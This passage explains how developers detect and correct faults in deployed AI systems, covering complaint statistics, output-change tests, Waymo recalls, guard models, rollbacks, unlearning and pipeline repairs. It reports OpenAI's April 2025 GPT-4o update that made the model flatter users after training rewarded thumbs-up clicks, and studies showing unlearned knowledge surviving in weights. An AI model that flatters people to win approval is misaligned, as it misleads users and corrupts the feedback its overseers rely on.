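If each request has a 0.8% chance of getting a bad answer, 100 requests have a 55% chance of including at least one, and 373 requests have a 95% chance. A busy office would get a bad answer within a day. But the person who receives it can't tell that a fault caused it, so the developer needs enough cases to see a rise above the usual level of complaints.

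Suppose that users complain about 5% of normal answers and about half of the misrouted ones. These rates are invented, but the share of misrouted requests is the 0.8% that Anthropic reported. The overall complaint rate becomes 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%. An engineer could look for the increase by comparing requests from before a change with requests from after it. The number of requests needed in each group is

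n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. For a rise from 5% to 5.36%, n is about 59,500, or 160 times the number of requests that would almost certainly include a bad answer.

Larger faults take far fewer requests to detect because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference in complaint rates. With 16% of requests misrouted, complaints would rise to 12.2%, and about 230 requests in each group would be enough to detect the fault. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where the reports became hard to ignore only after the load balancing change. If users complained about only a tenth of the misrouted answers, however, detecting the original 0.8% fault would take 4.7 million requests in each group.

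A service with millions of users handles 59,500 requests quickly, so low traffic cannot be the reason a fault goes unnoticed for weeks. But few users rate answers, and the complaint rate can easily move by 0.36 percentage points for other reasons, such as a product launch that brings in new users. A larger sample would confirm that the rate had moved but would not show why.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns audits of language models, warns that repeated queries to the same model provide less information than the same number of independent queries. Complaints also cluster, especially when follow-up questions return to the same faulty server. If each user sends 10 requests and ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. Each group then needs about 327,000 requests.

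Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An engineer who tests for an increase every hour, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will get more than one a day on average. Lowering the risk to 1 in 100,000 per test would prevent nearly all of them, but each group would need about 210,000 requests.

Recording where each answer came from helps far more than collecting more answers. If every complaint included the type of server, an engineer could compare misrouted requests with the rest. The complaint rates would be 50% for misrouted requests and 5% for the others, and a dozen or so requests of each kind would reveal the difference. About 1,500 requests would include a dozen misrouted ones. OpenAI made a similar change during the Codex investigation, updating its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

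The drawback is that someone has to record the right detail before the fault appears. Checking many details also produces false alarms, about five for every hundred tested at the 5% significance level.

Evaluations benefit from a similar idea. Kübler and colleagues recommend giving the old and new versions the same questions and looking only at those where one version is right and the other wrong. If the new version is no worse, about half of these flips should be losses. A clear majority of losses is evidence of a decline. The number of questions needed, again for an 80% chance of detection, is

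N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / d²

where f is the share of scores that flip and d is the drop in accuracy. The smaller 1.645 applies because the test looks for a decline only. If 10% of scores flip, about 690 questions can reveal a drop of 3 percentage points. With different questions for the two versions and accuracy near 50%, each version would need about 3,400.

With this method, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a larger Llama model. They also found that a compressed version of that model scored 18% instead of 57%, apparently because of a bug in the software that served it. Running questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong uses compute without adding information, and leaving them out nearly halved one large test set.

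By this arithmetic, an evaluation of ordinary size could have caught a 3% drop like the one caused by the line in Claude Code's prompt. Weeks of testing had found nothing, probably because the questions did not test the abilities that the line had damaged, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

### What each signal misses

Reports from users cover every kind of conversation, including ones that no tester would think of, and Anthropic credits them with helping it find the faults in both cases. Some users also investigate faults themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code.

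People report only the faults they notice. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but can stay hidden in an automated process until several tasks later. A faulty answer may also please the person who receives it, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. And a report seldom identifies the cause. Chen and colleagues found that faulty chips, wrong settings, code defects and misuse could all produce the same strange output.

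Continuous evaluation in production means sending questions with known answers through the same path as customers' requests. It does not depend on anyone's patience or mood, and it can find a routing fault that a separate test system would miss. It still has trouble detecting faults that affect a small share of traffic. If the wrong servers had answered 20 percentage points fewer questions correctly, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average by only 0.16 points. Even if only 2% of scores flipped, an engineer would have needed about 48,000 questions to detect that drop. If 16% of requests had been misrouted, about 300 questions would have been enough, even with 5% of scores flipping.

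A much cheaper test can detect changes in the model's output without judging whether the answers are right. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so they compared averages over many requests. The test could detect one extra step of training, and running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

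Chauvin and colleagues ran the test on 189 models offered by 10 companies for more than four months. They counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted replied, but neither would give details. The test cannot distinguish a repair from a fault, and it works only where a company reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the services they checked did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) deals with the harder case in which an outsider sees only the answers.

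Such tests are also much better at finding a change that affects every request than one that affects only some. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures how the chance of detecting an altered model depends on the share of answers that come from it. Chauvin and colleagues compared groups of 24 requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a group of that size has only an 18% chance of including even one of them.

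When a model runs on phones or in cars, the developer often cannot see its inputs, and users do not label them with the right answers. A drift alarm detects inputs that differ from the training data. *Nazar* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each device raises an alarm when the model's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. Single alarms are unreliable, so the devices also send details such as the place, the weather and the model version, and a central program finds conditions that many alarms have in common. Each device also uploads 1% of its inputs for retraining. On photographs taken from moving cars, adapting the model to the conditions the program found raised accuracy by 15% on average.

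A drift alarm of this kind misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, which could include reading an electronic 30 as 80. Field monitoring, the collection of records from devices in use, could still provide evidence of these mistakes. If a million phones each read 20 signs a day and uploaded 1% of the photographs, the maker would receive 200,000 photographs a day, including an average of two that the phones had misread. Somebody would have to check the photographs against the phones' answers. The maker could reduce this work by checking just the photographs from roadworks, but only if it already suspected electronic signs.

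AI agents now do much of the work that follows an alert. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a fast version of Codex had cut its incident investigations from hours to minutes. A month later, it described a system in which agents investigate ChatGPT slowdowns. An alert about speed or availability starts an agent, which searches for the cause and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. Another agent later checks whether the speed has recovered. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* that the agents had investigated 1,700 cases and found 600 root causes by November. Servers already measure how long each answer takes, so a slowdown can trigger an alert without any judgement of the answer. Anthropic's routing fault triggered no such alert, so agents that wait for one would not have started looking for it on 5 August.

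## Restricting, rolling back and retraining

Once engineers know which part of a system is at fault, they usually have several ways to correct it. They can switch off or restrict the faulty function within hours, but the fault remains. Retraining can remove a learned fault, but it takes weeks or months and changes other behaviour too. Prompt changes, guard models, rollbacks and edits to the weights fall somewhere in between. Developers often apply a quick correction first while they work on a slower one, so they have to judge how long the quick one will keep working.

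### Switching off and restricting

The fastest correction is to turn off the faulty function with a switch that the developer built in advance. Each copy of the system checks a setting before it uses the function, and the developer changes that setting. Users then also lose everything the function did well. If a phone misreads 1 sign in 100,000, switching off its sign reader prevents 99,999 correct readings for every wrong one.

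A restriction keeps the function but rules out the conditions that trigger the fault. For example, a robotaxi company already defines the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The company can narrow this domain by editing its maps and weather rules, without changing the driving model. The restriction works only if the company can recognise the dangerous conditions before a car reaches them.

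### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it into a creek. The Next Web attributes this to the software having no rule that required a full stop for water. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

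Waymo restricted its cars the same day. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, describes new weather controls and map changes for times and places where fast roads are more likely to flood. All 3,791 affected cars had the restriction on 20 April. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a recall, although no car had to visit a workshop and the final remedy was still in development.

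The restriction did not change what a car would do if it still met deep water. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, and an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had started before any flash flood advisory was issued. Its weather monitoring uses these advisories as one input. A passenger told the paper that her car had got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. Waymo did not answer the paper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which a weather rule would miss.

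The company then resorted to halting service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service resumed within days in Atlanta but not until September in San Antonio. By then Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and improved the software's ability to detect floodwater and adjust its route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

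*Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026) reported the return on 17 September, 150 days after the car entered the creek. The new detection software may be only a step towards the final remedy that Waymo promised in its recall. If it is the final remedy, it took at most 150 days.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic. The original fault may still have been fixed, because a car that stops in front of deep water avoids the danger that led to the recall, even if it blocks the road.

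A partial restriction can still greatly reduce exposure to a hazard. If Waymo's restriction kept its cars away from 90% of the flooded fast roads they would otherwise have met, 150 days with it allowed as much exposure as 15 days without it. If it kept them away from only half, 150 days with it were equivalent to 75 days without it. Nobody outside the company can say which estimate is closer.

### A restriction lifted too early

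Waymo had a second fault that spring. On six occasions in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the causes as failing to recognise the construction zone, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

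This time Waymo kept the restriction until it had dealt with the causes. It imposed the limit on 19 May, began installing new software 28 days later, and had it in every driverless car after 41 days. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still described the return to Bay Area freeways as days away on 30 July.

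In November, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Either the June software had missed some of the conditions that cause the fault, or a later update had made it less effective.

### Prompts and guard models

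A system prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can rewrite it in minutes, and the model receives the new version with the next request. This can correct behaviour the model can already avoid, such as flattery or long-windedness, but it cannot add an ability the model lacks. Companies that build their own products on a model usually write their own prompts, so a change to the prompt for the developer's chatbot does not affect those products.

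A line added to the prompt to correct a fault also applies to conversations that never had the fault, where it can do harm that testing misses, as Anthropic's 25-word limit did. Changing a prompt takes less time than making a new model, but it can affect just as many kinds of request.

A guard model is small enough to retrain separately, leaving the main model unchanged. When harmful answers are rare, however, most of the answers it blocks can be harmless. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that a guard catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million answers, it blocks 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless answers for each harmful one. The developer would have to cut the rate of wrong blocks to 0.1% to bring this ratio down to roughly one to one. The other 100 harmful answers still reach users, and attackers will look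 for wording that produces more of them.

A guard also has to detect the fault from its input. It can identify a recipe for a poison from a single answer, but praise for a business plan may be flattery or may be deserved, and a small classifier not trained to assess business plans cannot distinguish the two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and tested the resulting model. The April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

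Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true for any w above one third. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, so it passes its test. A second change of the same size would also pass if engineers tested it alone. With both changes w is 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

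The combined model generally did well in tests. OpenAI ran its standard sets of questions and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests measure, among other things, the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had added those same clicks to the training reward. Any behavior the new reward encouraged was therefore likely to score well in the A/B test.

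None of OpenAI's required pre-release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

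The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

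Most of the exposure happened before the prompt change, even though that change was quick. If the update spread evenly from midday on Thursday to midday on Friday, and the rollback did the same from Monday to Tuesday, then ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, ran the flattering model for the equivalent of four full days. Three of those days came before the prompt change. If the new prompt removed half of the flattery, it prevented the equivalent of half a day of exposure. Acting on the testers' doubts would have prevented all four days.

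The rollback removed the update's improvements along with its fault. The restored model was less sycophantic but still had the problem. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and was still testing new fixes, although the rollback was complete.

### When going back is not safe

Rolling back to an earlier version can fix a recent regression, as with GPT-4o, before anyone understands the fault. Engineers often treat a rollback as the safe choice because the earlier version has already served real users, but it does not fix a fault that the earlier version also has. Waymo's flood recall covers driving systems produced since March 2022 and lists all of them as defective, so the company had no sound version to go back to.

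The earlier version may also have worse faults, which people have stopped thinking about because a later update corrected them. Suppose the newest sign reader misreads 1 electronic sign in 100,000 readings, and the previous one misread 3 painted signs in 100,000. If a million phones each read 20 signs a day, a rollback would raise the number of wrong readings from 200 to 600 a day. A developer should compare everything known about the two versions, not only the fault in the news.

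Conditions can also change after an update. If drivers have spent six months with a phone that reads electronic signs correctly, they may have stopped checking the signs themselves. A version that reads 30 as 80 would then be more dangerous after a rollback than it was when new. Rolling back Codex in 2025 could have caused a similar problem, because its users had moved to longer sessions and more outside tools, and nobody had tested an older version under those conditions.

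Stored data can cause trouble in the same way. If the new version saves its notes on a conversation in a new format, the old version may misread or fail to open them. A rollback therefore has to include everything the model depends on.

Security fixes are the clearest exception, because once a fix is published, attackers can compare the two versions and work out where the hole was. If the same update made the phone misread signs, rolling it back would fix the sign reading but reopen a hole that attackers now know about. The maker would do better to keep the security fix, switch off the sign reader, and send out a hotfix for it.

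### Editing the weights

When no sound earlier version exists, a developer can try to change the faulty behaviour in the current weights. Fine-tuning continues training on a small set of new examples. Model editing alters selected weights to replace a particular fact. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or an ability from a model without retraining it from scratch. All three take much less computation than full retraining, but the behaviour may remain after it stops appearing in tests.

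*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time when the edited models had to write whole answers unaided, as they would in a live system. Earlier reports had put the success rate at roughly 96%. The paper traced much of that earlier success to tests that gave the model the correct answer so far at each step, which kept an early mistake from affecting the rest. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 edits in a row. These results fit the failures on negated sentences that Liu and colleagues found in the same year.

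In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning directly. They took models that had supposedly lost a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. On these questions, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied the answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

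A model can recover knowledge removed by unlearning without any new training. Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Such methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, for example, both values round to 0.3 at one decimal place.

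A fault that is hidden rather than removed may not matter to someone who uses the model exactly as the developer tested it. But a live model goes through compression, further fine-tuning and new prompts, any of which might bring the fault back. The developer would then see it as a new regression and could lose days looking for a recent cause. The 2026 experiments in which GPT-6 Astra repaired small networks are more encouraging about how well a repaired network can perform, but that is a separate question from whether the old behaviour can return.

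*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), offers a compromise between editing a model and retraining it from scratch. After unlearning, they partly scrambled a copy of the model and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learned the model's behaviour but little of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. It resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60–80% as much compute. The method is more thorough than an ordinary edit but slower.

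### Retraining

Retraining is the most thorough correction because it can change what the model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times as many as models given safeguards only after training. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

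Fixing most faults requires adding new examples more than deleting old ones. For the sign reader, the maker would have to label the new photographs of electronic signs, retrain the model, test it on every other kind of sign, and then send it to the deployed copies. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a hotfix for the cars' behaviour near stopped school buses that took 12 days to reach the whole fleet after passing its tests.

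Retraining also carries the widest risk of regressions, and the GPT-4o update was itself a round of further training. With a good stopgap in place, a developer can test a retrained model for longer instead of having to choose between leaving a known fault live and deploying a poorly tested correction.

The times below come from cases in this and earlier sections where possible, and the rest are rough estimates. Waymo's remedies were software updates, which may combine retrained models with new rules.

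| Correction | Time to take effect | What it leaves unfixed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the function off | Minutes to hours | The fault itself | Everything the function did well |
| Restrict where it runs | Same day for Waymo's 3,791 cars | The fault, in conditions that nobody foresees | Service in conditions that were safe |
| Change the prompt | Hours for GPT-4o | The learned tendency, and products with their own prompts | Answers that never had the fault |
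| Add or update a guard model | Days to weeks; at most 19 days for Fable 5 | The fault in the main model, and answers the guard misses | Harmless requests, through wrong blocks |
| Roll back | 6 minutes to spread Cloudflare's tested file, about 24 hours for GPT-4o | Any fault that the old version shares | Newer improvements, security fixes and stored data |
| Edit or fine-tune the weights | Hours to days, plus full testing | Related cases, and hidden behaviour that can return | Other knowledge and abilities |
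| Retrain | Weeks to months; Waymo's freeway software took 28 days to reach the first cars | Conditions missing from the new data | Any learned behaviour |

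## Redeploying a whole pipeline

Restoring or retraining a model may fix a fault only until the next training run, and many live systems retrain every night or continuously. The next run will bring the fault back if the fault comes from something every run uses, such as the collected data, the labels (the right answers attached to the examples), the code that computes features, or an index in which the model looks things up.

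A recommender chooses which videos, products or adverts to show someone. Suppose that a video app's recommender retrains every night on the last 30 days of logs, and the app starts to log videos as watched whenever they play automatically. After six days, the recommender has begun to promote videos that nobody chose. If engineers restore last week's model, that night's training run produces another faulty one. Correcting the logging code stops new bad labels, but the six bad days make up a fifth of the training data, and the last of them takes 30 days to drop out. The engineers therefore also have to relabel or delete the data from those days.

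Even relabelled logs are biased. A recommender influences its own future training data, which Sculley and colleagues call a feedback loop. During the six days, people mostly saw videos the faulty model recommended, so the logs contain little about the videos it rarely recommended.

Correcting an input can also do harm by itself. If a feature has always read 10% too high, the model has learned to allow for the error, so correct values will affect it like readings about 9% too low. Sculley and colleagues warn that such silent corrections have sudden effects on the model. Similarly, removing a workaround at Anthropic exposed a second bug.

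### The dependency closure

The dependency closure of a deployed model is everything it needs in matching versions: code, features, indexes, prompts and settings. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, reviews how software development changes when systems learn from data, and writes a system's configuration as

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d the data, f the feature definitions, θ the weights, p the prompt (if there is one) and e the environment in which the system runs. The system's behaviour depends on all six, so Alenezi argues that engineers should roll back the whole configuration and not the model alone.

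Suppose the video recommender uses each video's average watch time as a feature. The old version of the feature is in seconds, and the new one is in minutes. The old model gives a video 0.01 points per second, plus a bonus if the video is recent. Video A has an average watch time of 90 seconds and a bonus of 0.1, so it scores 1.0. Video B has an average of 20 seconds and a bonus of 0.4, so it scores 0.6. The new model gives 0.6 points per minute, so it produces the same scores.

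Engineers then find a fault in the new model and roll back the model but not the feature. The old model now receives 1.5 for video A and treats it as 1.5 seconds. Video A scores about 0.12 and video B about 0.40, so B moves ahead. Watch time hardly affects the ranking any more, and the app mostly shows whatever is newest. There is no error message because 1.5 is a valid number.

Many recommenders also use the model to compute an index in advance, which gives similar videos similar coordinates. Two versions of a model generally produce different coordinates, so the old model needs its old index too. A safe rollback would go roughly in this order:

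1. Pause scheduled training, so that no new model overwrites the repair.
2. Look up which feature version, index and settings the old model used when it last worked.
3. Start computing the old feature again under its own name, while the new one keeps running. If it is a seven-day average, recompute it from the last seven days of raw logs.
4. Load the old index and use the old model to add any videos that have appeared since.
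5. Replay recorded requests through the old model, feature and index together, and compare the scores with those from when they were live.
6. Switch a few copies and then the rest, changing all three parts of each copy at the same moment.
7. Correct the cause of the fault and the training data, including whatever the system logged during the incident, and then restart training.
8. Stop computing the new feature once nothing uses it.

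Both versions of the feature have to run during the switch because some copies still have the new model. Other systems may also have started using the new feature without telling the team that maintains it. Keeping both takes storage and maintenance, but deleting one too early causes a second incident.

### What a fast rebuild needs

If no earlier configuration is sound, the developer has to rebuild the faulty part and everything that depends on it. Doing this quickly requires saved versions of the data and the feature code, and a record, called lineage, of which versions went into each model. A developer who finds six days of bad logs can then use the lineage to list every model trained on them.

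Training also has to be reproducible, so that engineers can repeat an old run with one thing changed and see the effect. Alenezi cites an analysis of more than a million notebooks, the documents in which data scientists try out code, which found that most were not reproducible. Each step of the pipeline needs automatic tests of its output, because a bad file can otherwise pass straight to the next step, as Cloudflare's oversized feature file did. A rebuild needs spare computing capacity, since the machines that would run it are often busy with scheduled training. The team should rehearse the whole process in advance, including restoring old data.

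Alenezi calls an automatic test sound at level δ if a configuration that should fail has at most a probability δ of passing. If δ is 5%, a single faulty rebuild has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if engineers in a hurry submit 20 faulty rebuilds, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

Alenezi's paper contains no new measurements and acknowledges that the benefits of these practices are still poorly quantified. Interviews with engineers describe how the work is done. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) found deployment just as manual as the earlier stages of data science, although its researchers had expected it to be easier to automate. Engineers took turns on call and wrote rules by hand to catch bad outputs. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) describes a conflict between changing a pipeline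 quickly after a bug and documenting every change. A hurried repair that goes undocumented can make the next one slower. AI agents could now do much of this manual work, but they cannot look up changes that engineers did not record.

Much of the preparation is ordinary engineering. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines and found that most were not specific to machine learning. They had more to do with running one job across many machines. McGlohon (2021), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, gives their figures as 30% inherent to machine learning and 40% inherent to distributed systems, and lists poorly validated rollouts and overloaded servers among the common causes. Like Microsoft's incident counts, these figures probably leave out many wrong answers that caused no outage.

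### Waiting for the right answers

In a pipeline that is already automated, the step that usually takes longest is getting the right answers, first to train the new model and then to check it. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, estimate the length of a full repair, counted in predictions, as

L ≈ max(D, τ + 0.7W) + (τ + n₁/p) + (τ + n₂)

Here D is the time to detect the problem, and τ is the delay before the right answer to a prediction arrives. W is the size of the training set, of which at least 70% must have labels. The new model then goes through a two-stage canary. It first receives a share p of the traffic until n₁ of its predictions have labels, and then all of the traffic until n₂ more do.

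With the paper's standard settings (τ = 800, W = 2,700, n₁ = 300, p = 0.2 and n₂ = 600) and a detector that responds in time, the three parts come to 2,690, 2,300 and 1,400 predictions, or 6,390 in total. Waiting for labels accounts for 2,400 of these. The formula leaves out the training run, which is reasonable for the paper's small models.

The delay matters much more when the outcome takes a long time to observe. If a shop's model predicts whether a customer will return a purchase within 30 days, the three waits alone add up to 90 days. The shop can skip the first wait if the fault was in the feature code, because it already has labels for past purchases and can recompute the feature for them. This is a good reason to keep the raw data as well as the features computed from it.

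For a large language model, the training run can be the longest step. In a company with many models, the longest wait may be for a place in the schedule. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that feature changes that depend on retraining typically take three to six months at Meta.

### When retraining is the wrong repair

Retraining only helps if the new data are sound. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the right answers changes, for example when people's tastes in videos change, and retraining repairs the model. In data corruption, a broken sensor or a logging bug changes the inputs while the underlying relation stays the same. Retraining is then a mistake, because the model would learn from the broken inputs. A monitor that only counts mistakes may not distinguish the two.

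Sadeghian and colleagues designed a policy that retrains only when a detector has reported drift, enough labels have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If there is drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the policy alerts an engineer and keeps the current model. It rolls back a new model if it does worse than the old one in the canary or if the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback for corruption, the policy does not retrain until the inputs have been clean for 200 predictions in a row or a time limit has passed.

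They tested it against six other policies on 13 streams of data, including electricity prices, flight delays and readings from insect sensors. Some streams had artificial drift or corruption. Each policy scored a point for every correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback.

Sadeghian and colleagues' policy did not win throughout, although they had expected it to. When a retraining was penalized the same as one wrong prediction, the policy with the best average score on every stream was one that retrained either on a schedule or at every drift alarm. The new policy clearly beat both of these, and doing nothing, on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was high. On one of those streams, it did so only when the penalty equaled that of 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions.

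The new policy also needed enough time between changes to finish a repair. It beat the policy of retraining at every alarm on an insect stream where changes were at least 25,497 predictions apart, about four times the length of a full repair, but lost to it on two insect streams that changed more or less continuously.

Canaries and rollbacks also gave discouraging results. When retraining used few resources, removing the canary and the rollbacks that depend on it raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Sadeghian and colleagues also built a stream with subtle corruption that the input check almost never caught. Their policy rolled back at least one bad model in most runs, but over roughly 540,000 predictions it still scored about 26,000 points less than retraining at every alarm.

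These experiments are good evidence that canaries delay or reject many models that would have been improvements. They are weaker evidence against using canaries for robotaxis or chatbots, because every wrong prediction counted equally. Misjudging a cyclist would have counted no more than misjudging the price of electricity. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with most recommendations, frequent retraining with light checks may well be the better policy.

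### Withdrawing a feature without retraining

Sometimes the quickest repair is to stop using a faulty feature, but removing it all at once deprives the model of an input it has relied on. Di and colleagues describe a system at Meta that withdraws features gradually from models that rank adverts. Each day, the share of requests that include the feature falls, usually by 1–2 percentage points and by up to 10 in urgent cases. The models train continuously on fresh data, so they adapt as the feature is withdrawn and need no separate retraining.

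This works only if training uses the same values as the live model. If the logs still contained the full feature, the model would keep learning to rely on it. Meta avoids this mismatch, called training–serving skew, by logging the values the live model received.

In an online test with 50 important features, removing them suddenly lowered performance by 0.83%, while fading them out gradually lowered it by 0.37%. Recovering from the sudden removal also took 7 to 10 billion extra training examples. Since 2024, Meta has faded out 275 features and, by its own estimate, avoided about 140 retrainings. Engineers can stop a fade and restore the feature by changing a setting.

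Meta used the system mostly to save money, but correcting a fault involves a different trade-off, between removing the feature quickly and keeping the rankings good. A feature that fades by 2 percentage points a day takes 50 days to disappear, which allows as much exposure to its fault as 25 days of full use. At 10 points a day, it disappears in 10 days, with as much exposure as 5 days of full use. A feature that merely wastes storage can fade slowly, but one that leaks private data or causes dangerous errors should probably be removed at once, even if this makes the rankings worse for a while. Di and colleagues warn that models may still need retraining if they are especially sensitive to a feature. The method doesn't suit models that run on phones and stay the same between releases.

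### Delivering new weights in seconds

Once the developer has corrected a model, the new weights have to reach the servers. Recommender systems have the fastest methods for this because they constantly need to learn about new videos and users. In the usual design, training servers saved a complete copy of the model, tested it, and sent it to every data centre. A model can take up several terabytes, so each update took dozens of minutes.

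*Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese company Tencent reduced this to 2.4 seconds across 4,600 servers in six data centres. Servers compare versions with each other and fetch only the weights that have changed. The system does not save, test or send the complete model. On average, only about 3% of the weights changed in an hour.

Ekko monitors live results instead of testing the model before release. An older version of the model, trained on data from several minutes earlier, handles less than 1% of the traffic. If the current model starts to perform worse than the older one, Ekko restores an earlier state. In one test, going back by one minute took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds to reload a complete saved copy. These times do not include detecting the problem.

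The comparison with an older model is good at catching a sudden bad update. It would probably miss the mislabelled videos in the earlier example, because both models would have learned from the same bad labels within minutes. Fast delivery carries a faulty update to every server in seconds, before anyone has tested it.

At Meta, too many weights changed for Ekko's approach to save much. Ten minutes of training changed 58% of one large Meta model, compared with 4.3% of a particularly busy model at Tencent. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sends only the weights that matter most to accuracy, with a complete update from time to time. This reduced the amount of data sent by a factor of more than 13 and kept accuracy close to that of a fully up-to-date model. A model seven hours out of date lost more than 0.6% of its accuracy, a large loss for Meta,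 which had allowed less than 0.01% when designing other parts of the system.

With QuickUpdate, a server can hold a mixture of new and old weights. Matam and colleagues found that this did not reduce overall accuracy. However, the system ranks weights by how much training has changed them over time, so it may delay a correction that affects only a few rarely used weights. An engineer who wants to be certain that a fault is gone should send a complete update, which can take hours.

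### One template for many models

Large companies may run hundreds of models for similar tasks, each with its own features, settings and history. If the models share a fault, separate teams have to find and repair it in each one. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when Meta began to build its advert-ranking models from six shared templates.

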